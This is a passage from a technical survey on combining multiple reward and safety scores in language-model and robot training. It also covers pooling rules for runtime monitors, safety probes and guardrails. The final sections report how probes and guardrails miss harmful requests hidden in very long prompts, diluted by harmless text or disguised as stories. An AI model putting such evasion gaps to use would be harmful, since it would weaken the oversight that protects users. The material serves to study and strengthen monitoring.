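Several methods from 2026 are meant to keep the benefits of normalisation without this side effect. DVAO, by Jiang and colleagues, weights each normalised reward by its spread, so that rewards with little variation count for less. But this multiplication cancels the division by the spread during normalisation, so answers with the same weighted total again get the same advantage. CorrGRPO also uses the plain total and changes only the divisor, where it replaces each covariance between rewards with a correlation.

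Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, give a reward less weight as its average approaches the maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per setting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, instead drop answers whose normalised scores conflict. The strict version of their filter drops any answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another.

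The table applies these methods to the rule-breaking answer from the group of eight. The weights are equal. The GDPO and SA-MRPO values are from before the batch step, and SA-MRPO uses this group's averages.

| Method | Advantage of the rule-breaking answer |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with or without the division | 0.13 |
| GDPO | −1.54 |
| DVAO | 0.09 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.11 |
| SA-MRPO | 0.16 |
| GD²PO, strict filter | 0 (dropped) |

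Only GDPO discourages the answer that breaks the rule. The case is close, since raising the rule's weight from 1 to 1.2 would make the values for GRPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO negative. But it shows why methods designed to improve accuracy may not suit safety rules. SA-MRPO reduces a rule's weight because the policy nearly always follows it, which makes sense for answer format but not for a rule whose rare violations matter. The strict filter drops five of the eight answers, including the one that breaks the rule.

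### Paying for the easy requirement only after the hard one

A policy usually learns the easiest reward first. In the mathematics experiments of Liu and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. One remedy is to reduce the weight on length, but with the 7-billion-parameter model, only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed how often answers were too long. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect.

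A conditioned reward worked better. The model earns the easy reward only if its score on the harder requirement reaches a threshold t:

easy reward = its usual value if hard reward ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Here, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, so a total of 2 meant the answer was correct and short, 1 meant it was correct but too long, and 0 meant it was wrong. With separate rewards, a total of 1 could also mean the answer was short but wrong.

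| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditioned reward, the model was more accurate than before training and still wrote far fewer overlong answers. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditioned. Verma's search agent improved when rewards for good search behaviour similarly depended on the answer being correct.

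Conditioning should also prevent the failure that Wang found. If the agents could earn the prediction reward only by completing the task, that reward would be zero in every failed attempt, so the division would have nothing to enlarge. However, a group in which no answer meets the hard requirement would then give no signal about the easy one either, so a policy that rarely succeeds would learn little about either requirement until its success rate rose.

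## Keeping requirements separate: constraints, priorities and trade-off sets

A designer can avoid merging every requirement into one reward by setting limits on some of them, ranking them in a strict order, or producing several policies with different trade-offs and choosing between them later.

### Constrained training

Constrained training maximises one score while keeping others within limits. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model R on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model C on the harmlessness judgements. Annotators also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and these labels set the zero point of the cost, so that a positive cost indicates a harmful answer and a negative cost a safe one. The cost is therefore a requirement score with its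 sign reversed.

Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the update moves it towards a higher value of R − λC. Here λ is the penalty weight, also known as a Lagrange multiplier.
2. The training code compares the average cost with the limit. If the average is too high, λ rises. If it is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

The designer chooses the limit on the average cost, and training determines the weight, λ. Suppose the limit is 0 and each update adds a tenth of the average cost to λ. An average cost of 2 raises λ from 1 to 1.2, and a later average of −3 lowers it to 0.9.

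### What an average limit allows

Dai and colleagues first aim for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limit the average cost instead, which permits the safety compensation described earlier. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* gives an example in which two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so λ falls even though the second answer is unsafe.

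The same paper proposes rectified policy optimisation (RePO) as a remedy. RePO counts negative costs as zero before averaging, which gives these two answers an average penalty of 2.5. Because this average is never negative, λ can only rise, so the method caps λ. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
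| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was far below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO cut that share to 8.5%, so its penalty reduces unsafe answers but doesn't rule them out. The first two columns come from the same cost model that guided the training, which probably makes both methods look safer than they are. GPT-4 was a much stricter judge, on a mostly different set of prompts, but it also rated RePO safer.

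*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty weight and also sets negative costs to zero, but only after averaging costs across answers. Two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the penalty is zero. Setting negative costs to zero before averaging would give a positive penalty. The paper does not limit each answer's cost separately because training against the worst violation could be brittle.

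In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sort the costs of the new model and a reference model, then compare them rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's cost is no higher at any rank. In training, however, they require only a minimum average improvement, and ranks that got worse count as zero. Suppose the reference model's costs are −1 and 1, and the new model's are −10 and 5. The first rank improves by 9 and the second worsens by 4, so the measured improvement is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, although the worst answer is now more harmful. They acknowledge that a positive value doesn't prove improvement at every rank. Their method can also give the highest costs more weight, which would reduce the problem. They report that their model's answers are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and similarly helpful, including on a test set unlike the training data.

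*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is answering.

Researchers who train robots on temporal-logic tasks have applied safety limits closer to the level of individual events. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi) constrains the expected value of a run's lowest safety margin. Safe moments therefore can't offset an unsafe one in the same run, but safe runs can still offset unsafe runs because the constraint is on an average. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) goes further by requiring safety in every state from which a safe route exists. Where none exists, the robot should minimise its worst violation instead of pursuing the task. However, the training update replaces this requirement with a limit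 on an average over states and subgoals.

### Limits with GRPO

Another problem is that GRPO can cancel the penalty weight. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a vision-language model to decline harmful requests. A scorer estimates the probability p that an answer gives harmful help, and the basic reward is 1 − p. Adding a penalty with weight λ makes the reward 1 − (1 + λ)p. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 + λ, just as it cancelled the prediction reward's coefficient in the household-task experiments. In Han's runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers to new adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% after training without limits.

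The training code can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation. It can also normalise the reward and each cost separately before weighting them, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) do in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate normalisation to train robot models that act on images and instructions.

Han also found that a limit can fail because the scorer's average is wrong. If the scorer overstates the true rate by b and the limit is ε, λ settles where the true rate is ε − b. Han's scorer put the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when it was really 2%. Meeting a 10% limit would have required a true rate of −6%, which is impossible, so the penalty on refusing kept growing even though the model rarely refused harmless requests. This worked against training it to refuse harmful ones.

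A scorer can rank answers well and still have this fault. Squaring every probability, for example, changes the average but not the order. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a cost model with high accuracy had the opposite bias. It underestimated the average cost, and the policy exceeded its cost limit.

Han corrected the scorer with 200 labelled answers for each question it had to judge. The table shows averages over three runs, with limits of 10% on both harmful help and refusals.

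| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, separate normalisation | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, separate normalisation, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The limit does not predict the rate on new prompts. Han trained on prompts that the original model sometimes answered harmfully, which may differ in difficulty from the test prompts. In another set of runs, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave test rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Tightening the limit made the model safer, but the run with the 5% limit still exceeded it.

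Girgis and colleagues used a driving benchmark to test constraints. The benchmark score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. Otherwise it is a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. They compared training directly on this score with training on weighted sums and with training that required 99% compliance with the first three rules.

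| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Limits, combined before normalisation | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Limits, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 0.516 |

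Training on the benchmark score produced a lower benchmark score than training with limits. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gate, which removes the learning signal whenever the car breaks any rule. An older constrained method that doesn't use GRPO scored 0.737 and 0.536, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the limits. But the limits weren't fully met, and the best GRPO version stayed within the drivable area only 92.8% of the time in the real test scenes.

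The same researchers trained models on school mathematics, with short answers as the main reward and correctness as a constraint. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% when trained with GDPO, but its answers were about twice as long.

### Strict priority orders

A strict priority order compares policies on the most important requirement and considers the next one only if they tie. Leximin first compares each policy's lowest score, whichever requirement that score is for. Hierarchical reward shaping encodes the priorities in a single reward, whereas the methods below keep the requirements separate during training.

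If the robot has a short list of possible actions in each state, the training code can work through the requirements in order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) finds the best achievable value for the first requirement and removes every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance. It then repeats this step for each later requirement, using only the actions that remain.

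This doesn't work when the possible actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, apply the priorities to the gradients instead:

1. They compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each requirement.
2. They take the gradient of the lowest-ranked requirement and change it as little as possible until the result, d, satisfies gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every requirement. A negative product would mean that moving along d makes requirement i worse.
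3. They move the policy's parameters a small step along d.

Suppose a warehouse robot's policy has two parameters. The gradient for distance from people is (1, 0), and the gradient for delivery time is (−1, 1). Following the delivery-time gradient would bring the robot closer to people. Removing the conflicting part leaves (0, 1), which improves delivery time and, for a small enough step, leaves distance almost unchanged.

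If the gradient for delivery time were (−1, 0), nothing would remain after removing the conflict, and training would stop even though following (1, 0) could still improve distance. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by randomly choosing how many of the top requirements to include in each update. If no useful direction exists, they drop the lowest-ranked requirement and try again.

In a simulated test, an agent had four tasks: stay on a map, avoid an obstacle, reach one goal, and then reach another. One earlier method got stuck on the third task and never completed the fourth, and another didn't learn to avoid the obstacle. The new method completed all four. But the test was simple, and the computing time grows quickly with the number of tasks. Finding the direction for one update took about a millisecond with one task and 3 seconds with 100. With 100 tasks, the method was no faster than standard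 software.

Lower-priority requirements may also never affect which policy is chosen, because exact ties between continuous scores are rare. Suppose policy A has an average distance score of 0.801 and never delivers on time, while policy B scores 0.800 and always does. Under a strict priority order, A is chosen. With a tolerance of 0.01, the two policies would tie on distance and B would win on punctuality, but someone has to decide how much distance the robot may give up for punctuality by setting that tolerance. The designer could instead treat all distance scores above 0.3 as equally good, which turns the top priority into a limit.

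Converting a priority order into a single number can also reverse the order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals using five primary and four secondary pass-or-fail criteria. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7, while one that meets all nine scores only 5. The formula is meant to put primary criteria first, but revising the first proposal to meet a fourth primary criterion would lower its reward from 7 to 4.

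### The Pareto front

A designer who doesn't want to fix limits or priorities in advance can keep a set of policies and choose later. The useful candidates are on the Pareto front, where a policy can't do better on one requirement without doing worse on another.

Suppose a robot can achieve three outcomes on two requirements, where 0 counts as a failure and anything higher as a pass:

| Outcome | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 | Sum with weights w and 1 − w | Minimum |
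|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three outcomes are on the Pareto front. But for any weight w, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so a weighted sum always ranks X or Y above the balanced outcome, Z. Trying many different weights therefore can't select Z, but maximizing the lower of the two scores does.

A robot could also choose between X and Y by tossing a coin before each run. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats Z on both requirements. But every run would fail one requirement, so averaging the lower score from each run gives the coin toss 0, compared with 0.4 for Z.

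**Tchebycheff scalarisation** can reach outcomes such as Z. It starts from an ideal score zᵢ for each requirement, usually the best score achievable on that requirement alone, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

largest of w₁(z₁ − s₁), …, wₙ(zₙ − sₙ)

This is equivalent to a weighted minimum, because minimising the largest weighted shortfall is the same as maximising the smallest value of wᵢ(sᵢ − zᵢ). In the example, the ideal scores are (1, 1). With equal weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 1 for X and Y and 0.6 for Z, so Z wins. Z also wins with unequal weights if the first requirement has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the total weight.

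Any outcome on the front can rank first under some set of weights if all its scores are below the ideal. Setting each weight to 1/(zᵢ − sᵢ) makes all its weighted shortfalls equal to 1. Another outcome could rank above it only by having a smaller shortfall on every requirement, and no outcome can do that because the first is on the front.

Like the minimum, the formula is subject to shadowing. With equal weights, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have the same largest shortfall. A smooth version replaces the maximum with log-sum-exp:

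(1/β) · ln(e^(βw₁(z₁ − s₁)) + … + e^(βwₙ(zₙ − sₙ)))

This gives (0.4, 0.6) the better value, but β again has to be chosen carefully. Lower values are better, so with weights of 1 and β = 10, Z ranks ahead of X, at about 0.67 against 1.00. At β = 0.5, Z gets 1.99 and X gets 1.95, so the smooth version ranks X, the unbalanced outcome, first, as a weighted sum would.

A Pareto front becomes less useful as the number of requirements grows. Suppose two outcomes have independent, random scores. With two requirements, one outcome beats the other on both half the time. With 15, one beats the other on all of them only once in 16,384 cases, so almost every outcome is on the front and somebody still has to choose among them. Finding the front by trying every combination of weights in steps of 10% also takes far more training runs, from 11 for two requirements to nearly 2 million for 15.

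### Mixing policies

PRISM, a method Liang and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids retraining for every trade-off. It trains one "positive" policy for each reward. To learn what to avoid, it also trains a single "negative" policy towards answers that do badly on any of the rewards. The policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix that the model receives with the prompt.

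To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the method computes a combined score for every possible token. It adds the positive policies' scores, weighted by α₁ to αₙ, and subtracts the negative policy's score, weighted by γ. Users can change these weights without retraining.

The ideal policy in the derivation by Liang and colleagues makes an answer more likely in proportion to

e^(η(α₁R₁ + … + αₙRₙ − γψ))

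where R₁ to Rₙ are the rewards, η sets the strength of training, and ψ is a penalty that is large when any reward is low. Without the penalty, this is the same as training on a weighted sum of the rewards, so mixing only the positive policies would still favour X and Y over Z. The penalty can change that. Suppose α₁, α₂ and γ are all 1 and ψ is minus the lower reward. The expression in brackets is then 1 for X and Y and 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 for Z. The negative policy therefore provides the protection against one-sided answers, while separate training is meant to reduce interference between rewards.

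The table shows the share of answers to GPQA, a hard science test, that were both correct and in the right format.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 6.3% | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Product of rewards | 9.6% | 11.2% | 24.1% |
| GDPO | 8.7% | 21.4% | 26.8% |
| PRISM | 28.4% | 25.7% | 28.6% |

PRISM did best with all three models, but only by about one point with the largest. Most of its gain with DeepSeek came from format compliance, which was 81% against 28% for the next best method, while accuracy was 33% against 31%. Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points across two science tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match the three figures it summarises. Recalculating that average reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

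### Whether one number can be enough

The case for a single number rests on expected utility theory. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out its four axioms about preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
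- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the chooser prefers.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the chooser acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Silver and colleagues argue in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that a single reward is sufficient. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

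Strict priorities violate continuity. Under continuity, some small risk of injury is acceptable if it makes a delivery on time instead of late. Someone who puts safety strictly first would accept no such risk. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if one outcome is infinitely bad in this sense and the other axioms hold, two numbers are needed to represent the preferences. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected utility if it doesn't happen.

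However, almost every useful action carries some risk. A robot that puts the probability of safety strictly first would have to stay parked if driving raised the chance of injury by one in a billion. Most people accept such risks, for example when they drive to a shop, so continuity describes many real choices better than strict priority does. Shakerinava and colleagues limit strict priorities to cases where trade-offs are unacceptable, which may be uncommon.

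Limits on averages violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose a warehouse allows one near miss per 100 trips. A risky shortcut is acceptable if the other trips are safe and unacceptable if they have used up the allowance, although the shortcut is equally dangerous in both cases. The same flaw lets very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. The best policy under such limits may also have to choose some actions at random.

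But the theorem doesn't justify adding requirement scores together. It guarantees a suitable number for each complete outcome, and that number could be the minimum of the scores. In the example with X, Y and Z, maximising the expected minimum chooses Z and satisfies all four axioms.

Simple sums can also work well in practice. Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding the losses (the errors that training minimises) from several tasks matched more complex methods when the simple method was properly tuned and regularised. But a large network can often improve on several tasks at once, and the choice of rule matters most when requirements conflict. In the driving experiments of Girgis and colleagues, training with equal weights made the model worse. With the largest model in the PRISM experiments, however, the plain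 sum scored only 0.6 points below PRISM overall and slightly above GDPO.

### Where the single number returns

Constrained training still updates the policy with one number, the reward minus the weighted costs. The separate limits help set the weights, but in a single update a high reward can outweigh a high cost. In a strict priority order, the tolerances determine how much of a higher-priority requirement the system may give up. With PRISM, whoever sets the mixing weights chooses the trade-off.

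With a Pareto front, developers can postpone choosing between trade-offs until they have to pick one policy. They must then decide whether to release it, which reduces all the results to yes or no. A developer who requires every limit to hold is applying the minimum rule to the test results, while a committee that weighs strengths against weaknesses is using weights that it may never write down. But the developer still has the separate results, so if they decide against release, they know which requirements need work.

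## Monitoring a running system with one number

A monitor has to judge a run before it ends, when some of the measurements that determine its robustness (the score STL gives the whole run) haven't been taken yet. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) introduced the approach that most later monitors follow. These monitors compute two numbers, the lowest and highest robustness the finished run could still have.

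### Bounds on an unfinished run

The monitor first assigns every predicate an interval at every moment. For a past moment, both ends equal the measured margin. For a future moment, they are the lowest and highest margins that are physically possible. The monitor then applies the usual minimums and maximums separately to the lower and upper ends.

The table shows this for the earlier five-step warehouse run, in which the robot must always stay more than 0.5 m from people and must come within 1 m of the drop-off point between steps 2 and 4. The table assumes all distances are between 0 and 30 m.

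| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person margin | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bounds for "always" | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.5 to 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Drop-off margin | −3.0 | −1.9 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bounds for "eventually" | −29 to 1 | −29 to 1 | −0.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 |

A negative upper bound means the run has broken the requirement, whatever happens next. A positive lower bound means the run has met it. Otherwise the verdict is unknown. Here the monitor can confirm the delivery at step 3, but it can't confirm the safe distance until the last step because the robot could still hit somebody.

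The bounds can only tighten, because each new measurement replaces an interval with a single value inside it, and narrowing the inputs to a minimum or maximum never widens the result. The monitor's verdicts are therefore final, but the upper bound can't rise when the system's behaviour improves.

### Violation masking and evolution masking

In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues of a vehicle with a speed limit of 10, the upper bound falls from about 8 to −5 by time 30. It stays there even when the vehicle slows down and later breaks the limit again.

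Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lost information. In violation masking, the first violation hides later ones, such as the one at time 40. Evolution masking is the more general problem that the bound doesn't reflect changes in the system's behaviour, such as the vehicle slowing down after time 30. This can happen without any violation, as when the vehicle slows down after time 10 while still within the limit.

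Masking matters when the system keeps operating after the first violation. For example, a driver who needs a warning near the speed limit gets no useful information from a number that has been stuck since the first violation. Masking does no harm if the first violation ends the run, as when the monitor triggers an emergency stop.

One remedy is to reset the monitor when the vehicle breaks the limit. The reset discards the data from the earlier part of the run, so the monitor's upper bound can become positive again after the violation ends. This reveals the second violation, but the bound still can't rise between resets.

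Zhang and colleagues propose the other remedy, which is to track which moments cause the violation. The yes/no version of their causation monitor collects the measurements that make the formula false. If the latest measurement is one of them, the monitor marks the present moment as a cause of the violation. The numerical version, called the causation distance, measures how far the latest measurement is from being a cause.

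| Time | Vehicle | Classic upper bound | With resets | Causation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | over the limit, getting faster | falls to −5 | falls to −5 | falls to −5 |
| 30 to 35 | over the limit, slowing down | −5 | −5 | rises to 0 |
| 35 to 40 | under the limit | −5 | positive | positive |
| 40 to 45 | over the limit again | −5 | negative | negative |

For a plain speed limit, the causation distance is just the current margin, 10 minus the speed, so a speedometer would be equally useful. The method is more useful when a requirement links different moments. In another example, a car that goes faster than 10 must start braking within 5 time units. It exceeds 10 at time 20 and keeps accelerating until time 30, so the violation becomes certain at time 25. The current acceleration alone isn't enough to tell whether the car is contributing to a violation, because accelerating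 does so only if the car was too fast during the last 5 time units and hasn't braked since. The causation distance accounts for this history. It is −3 at time 30 and 5 at time 35, after the car has braked.

Switching to the causation distance loses no information, because its lowest value so far always equals the classic upper bound. But "cause" has a narrow meaning here. The monitor identifies which measurements made the formula false, but not the fault behind the car's acceleration.

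### What the extra information costs

Zhang and colleagues measured the computing time for monitoring on two simulated car systems, with ten random inputs for each of four requirements. The table shows the average times in milliseconds per run.

| Requirement | Classic | With resets | Causation, yes/no | Causation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-mixture error stays small | 14.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 15.1 |
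| Large fuel-mixture error never lasts long | 26.8 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| System corrects a large fuel-mixture error soon | 42.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
| Engine slows soon after the car exceeds 50 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 96.1 | 31.2 |

Simulating a run took nearly a second, and even the slowest monitor added only about a tenth to that time. The causation distance took at most about twice as long as the classic bounds, and its running time was also predictable. For the last requirement, it took 30 to 32 ms on every input, while the yes/no version took 17 to 253 ms because it has to collect the offending measurements.

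These figures are for one requirement at a time. If an engineer joins many requirements with "and", masking over time adds to the shadowing between requirements. Once a run has broken one requirement by 5, the classic upper bound stays at −5 or lower, and no milder violation of any requirement can change it. The causation distance recovers over time, but it takes the lowest value across requirements, so at any moment it shows only the worst one. The yes/no version records all the broken requirements.

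The simplest solution is a separate monitor for each requirement. If the times for each requirement add up, computing causation distances for 200 requirements would take roughly 3 to 16 seconds per run on the laptop that Zhang and colleagues used. But nobody can watch 200 displays, so the operator will probably still want one alarm.

### One alarm from many detectors

Detectors usually give higher scores to more suspicious behaviour, the reverse of requirement scores. Raising the alarm when the highest detector score passes a threshold is therefore like taking the minimum of the requirement scores.

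Suppose a system has 20 detectors with scores from 0 to 1. If one detector gives 1 and the others give 0, the average is 0.05, the same as if all 20 had given a negligible 0.05. The highest score is 1, so it keeps the warning. But it also keeps every detector's mistakes. If each detector gives a false alarm on 1% of safe runs, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

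1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 200 detectors it is 87%. An operator who gets a false alarm on most runs will soon stop responding.

To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 1%, each of the 20 detectors can flag only about 0.05% of safe runs. This requires higher thresholds, so the detectors miss more violations. The table assumes that each detector's score is normally distributed on safe runs and that a violation raises the score by a fixed number of standard deviations.

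| Alarm rule | False alarms | Missed when one score rises by 3 | Missed when all 20 scores rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, 1% per detector | 18% | 21% | 14% |
| Highest score, 0.05% per detector | 1% | 61% | 80% |
| Average score | 1% | 95% | 2% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the average almost always misses a single clear violation but is much better at detecting a slight deterioration everywhere. A warehouse could use both rules, since a robot passing one worker too closely resembles the first pattern and a bad calibration resembles the second.

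The detectors needn't share the false alarms equally. If the distance detector is allowed false alarms on 0.5% of safe runs and the other 19 share the remaining 0.5%, the distance detector misses about 34% of violations of size 3 and each of the others misses about 68%. The thresholds act like weights, because they determine which violations the system is most likely to miss.

Real detectors are rarely independent. If all 20 raised false alarms on the same runs, the overall false-alarm rate at the original thresholds would be only 1%, and the stricter thresholds would miss violations for no benefit. The rate would rise to 20% if no two detectors ever raised a false alarm on the same run. An engineer can avoid guessing how much the false alarms overlap by recording the highest detector score on each of many safe runs and choosing a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed.

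Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding detectors does. If a single detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per check, a run with 60 independent checks has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Averages and maximums over a long text

The same choice arises with monitors for language models because they often score a text piece by piece and then pool the scores into one. Many use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at each token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several pooling rules for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

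| Pooling rule | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, maximum when tested | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and testing | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

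The plain average worked reasonably well on short prompts but almost never worked on long ones. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −0.999, so the attack barely changes it. Learned weights helped only a little. Replacing the weighted average with the maximum caught every long attack but flagged nearly half of the harmless long prompts.

Part of that false-alarm rate comes from the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose using short prompts. A maximum taken over 900,000 tokens has far more chances to pass the same threshold by accident. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

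Averaging scores over a short window and then taking the highest window average gave a much better balance. If harmless tokens score −1, one stray token with a score of 5 raises the average of its 10-token window only to −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 5, raise theirs to 5. Taking the maximum over individual tokens gives both texts a score of 5. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a related probe that replaces the hard maximum over windows with a weighted average that favours high-scoring windows, much like the smooth rules for combining requirements.

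Kramár and colleagues tried remedies other than pooling. When they included long prompts in the training of a probe with learned weights, it missed 1.3% of long attacks, with 1.2% false alarms, but training took 22 times the resources. They also tried sending only the cases where the probe was unsure, about 8%, to a full language model. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty was large. No pooling rule solved the whole problem, since the windowed probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

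A monitor that scores an answer while the model is writing it can't use the final average. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) can stop an answer partway through and can't undo this, so its training partly uses the highest score so far, which can only rise, just as the STL upper bound can only fall. Using the highest score alone would give a gradient only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so the training also uses the score at every token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages scores over a sliding window in training. At run time, it uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new score with the previous average, so it stores only one number.

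### Dilution without an explicit average

A language model that gives one verdict on a whole text has no visible pooling rule, but it can also miss short harmful passages. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. They placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The share of harmful texts that the guardrails caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 15 to 86 points.

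Chen and colleagues also filled the texts with copies of the harmful passage, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the earlier loss came from the harmless text around the passage. In the six guardrails whose internals they examined, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

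*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar effect when models had to pick out the harmful sentences in a text. As the number of harmless sentences grew, the models found fewer of the harmful ones and mislabelled more harmless ones. Their answers still suggested that they could roughly estimate how much of the text was harmful. An average preserves the same kind of information, but it doesn't identify which sentences a moderator needs to remove.

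Chen and colleagues then split each text into chunks, with the chunk size depending on the text's length, and counted the text as unsafe if the guardrail flagged the whole text or any chunk. For six guardrails, the average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 65 to 82. But false alarms on safe texts rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The increase could be larger in practice, because they had removed any Wikipedia passage that one of several guardrails flagged. Ordinary text contains such passages, and each one gives the chunked monitor another chance of a false alarm.

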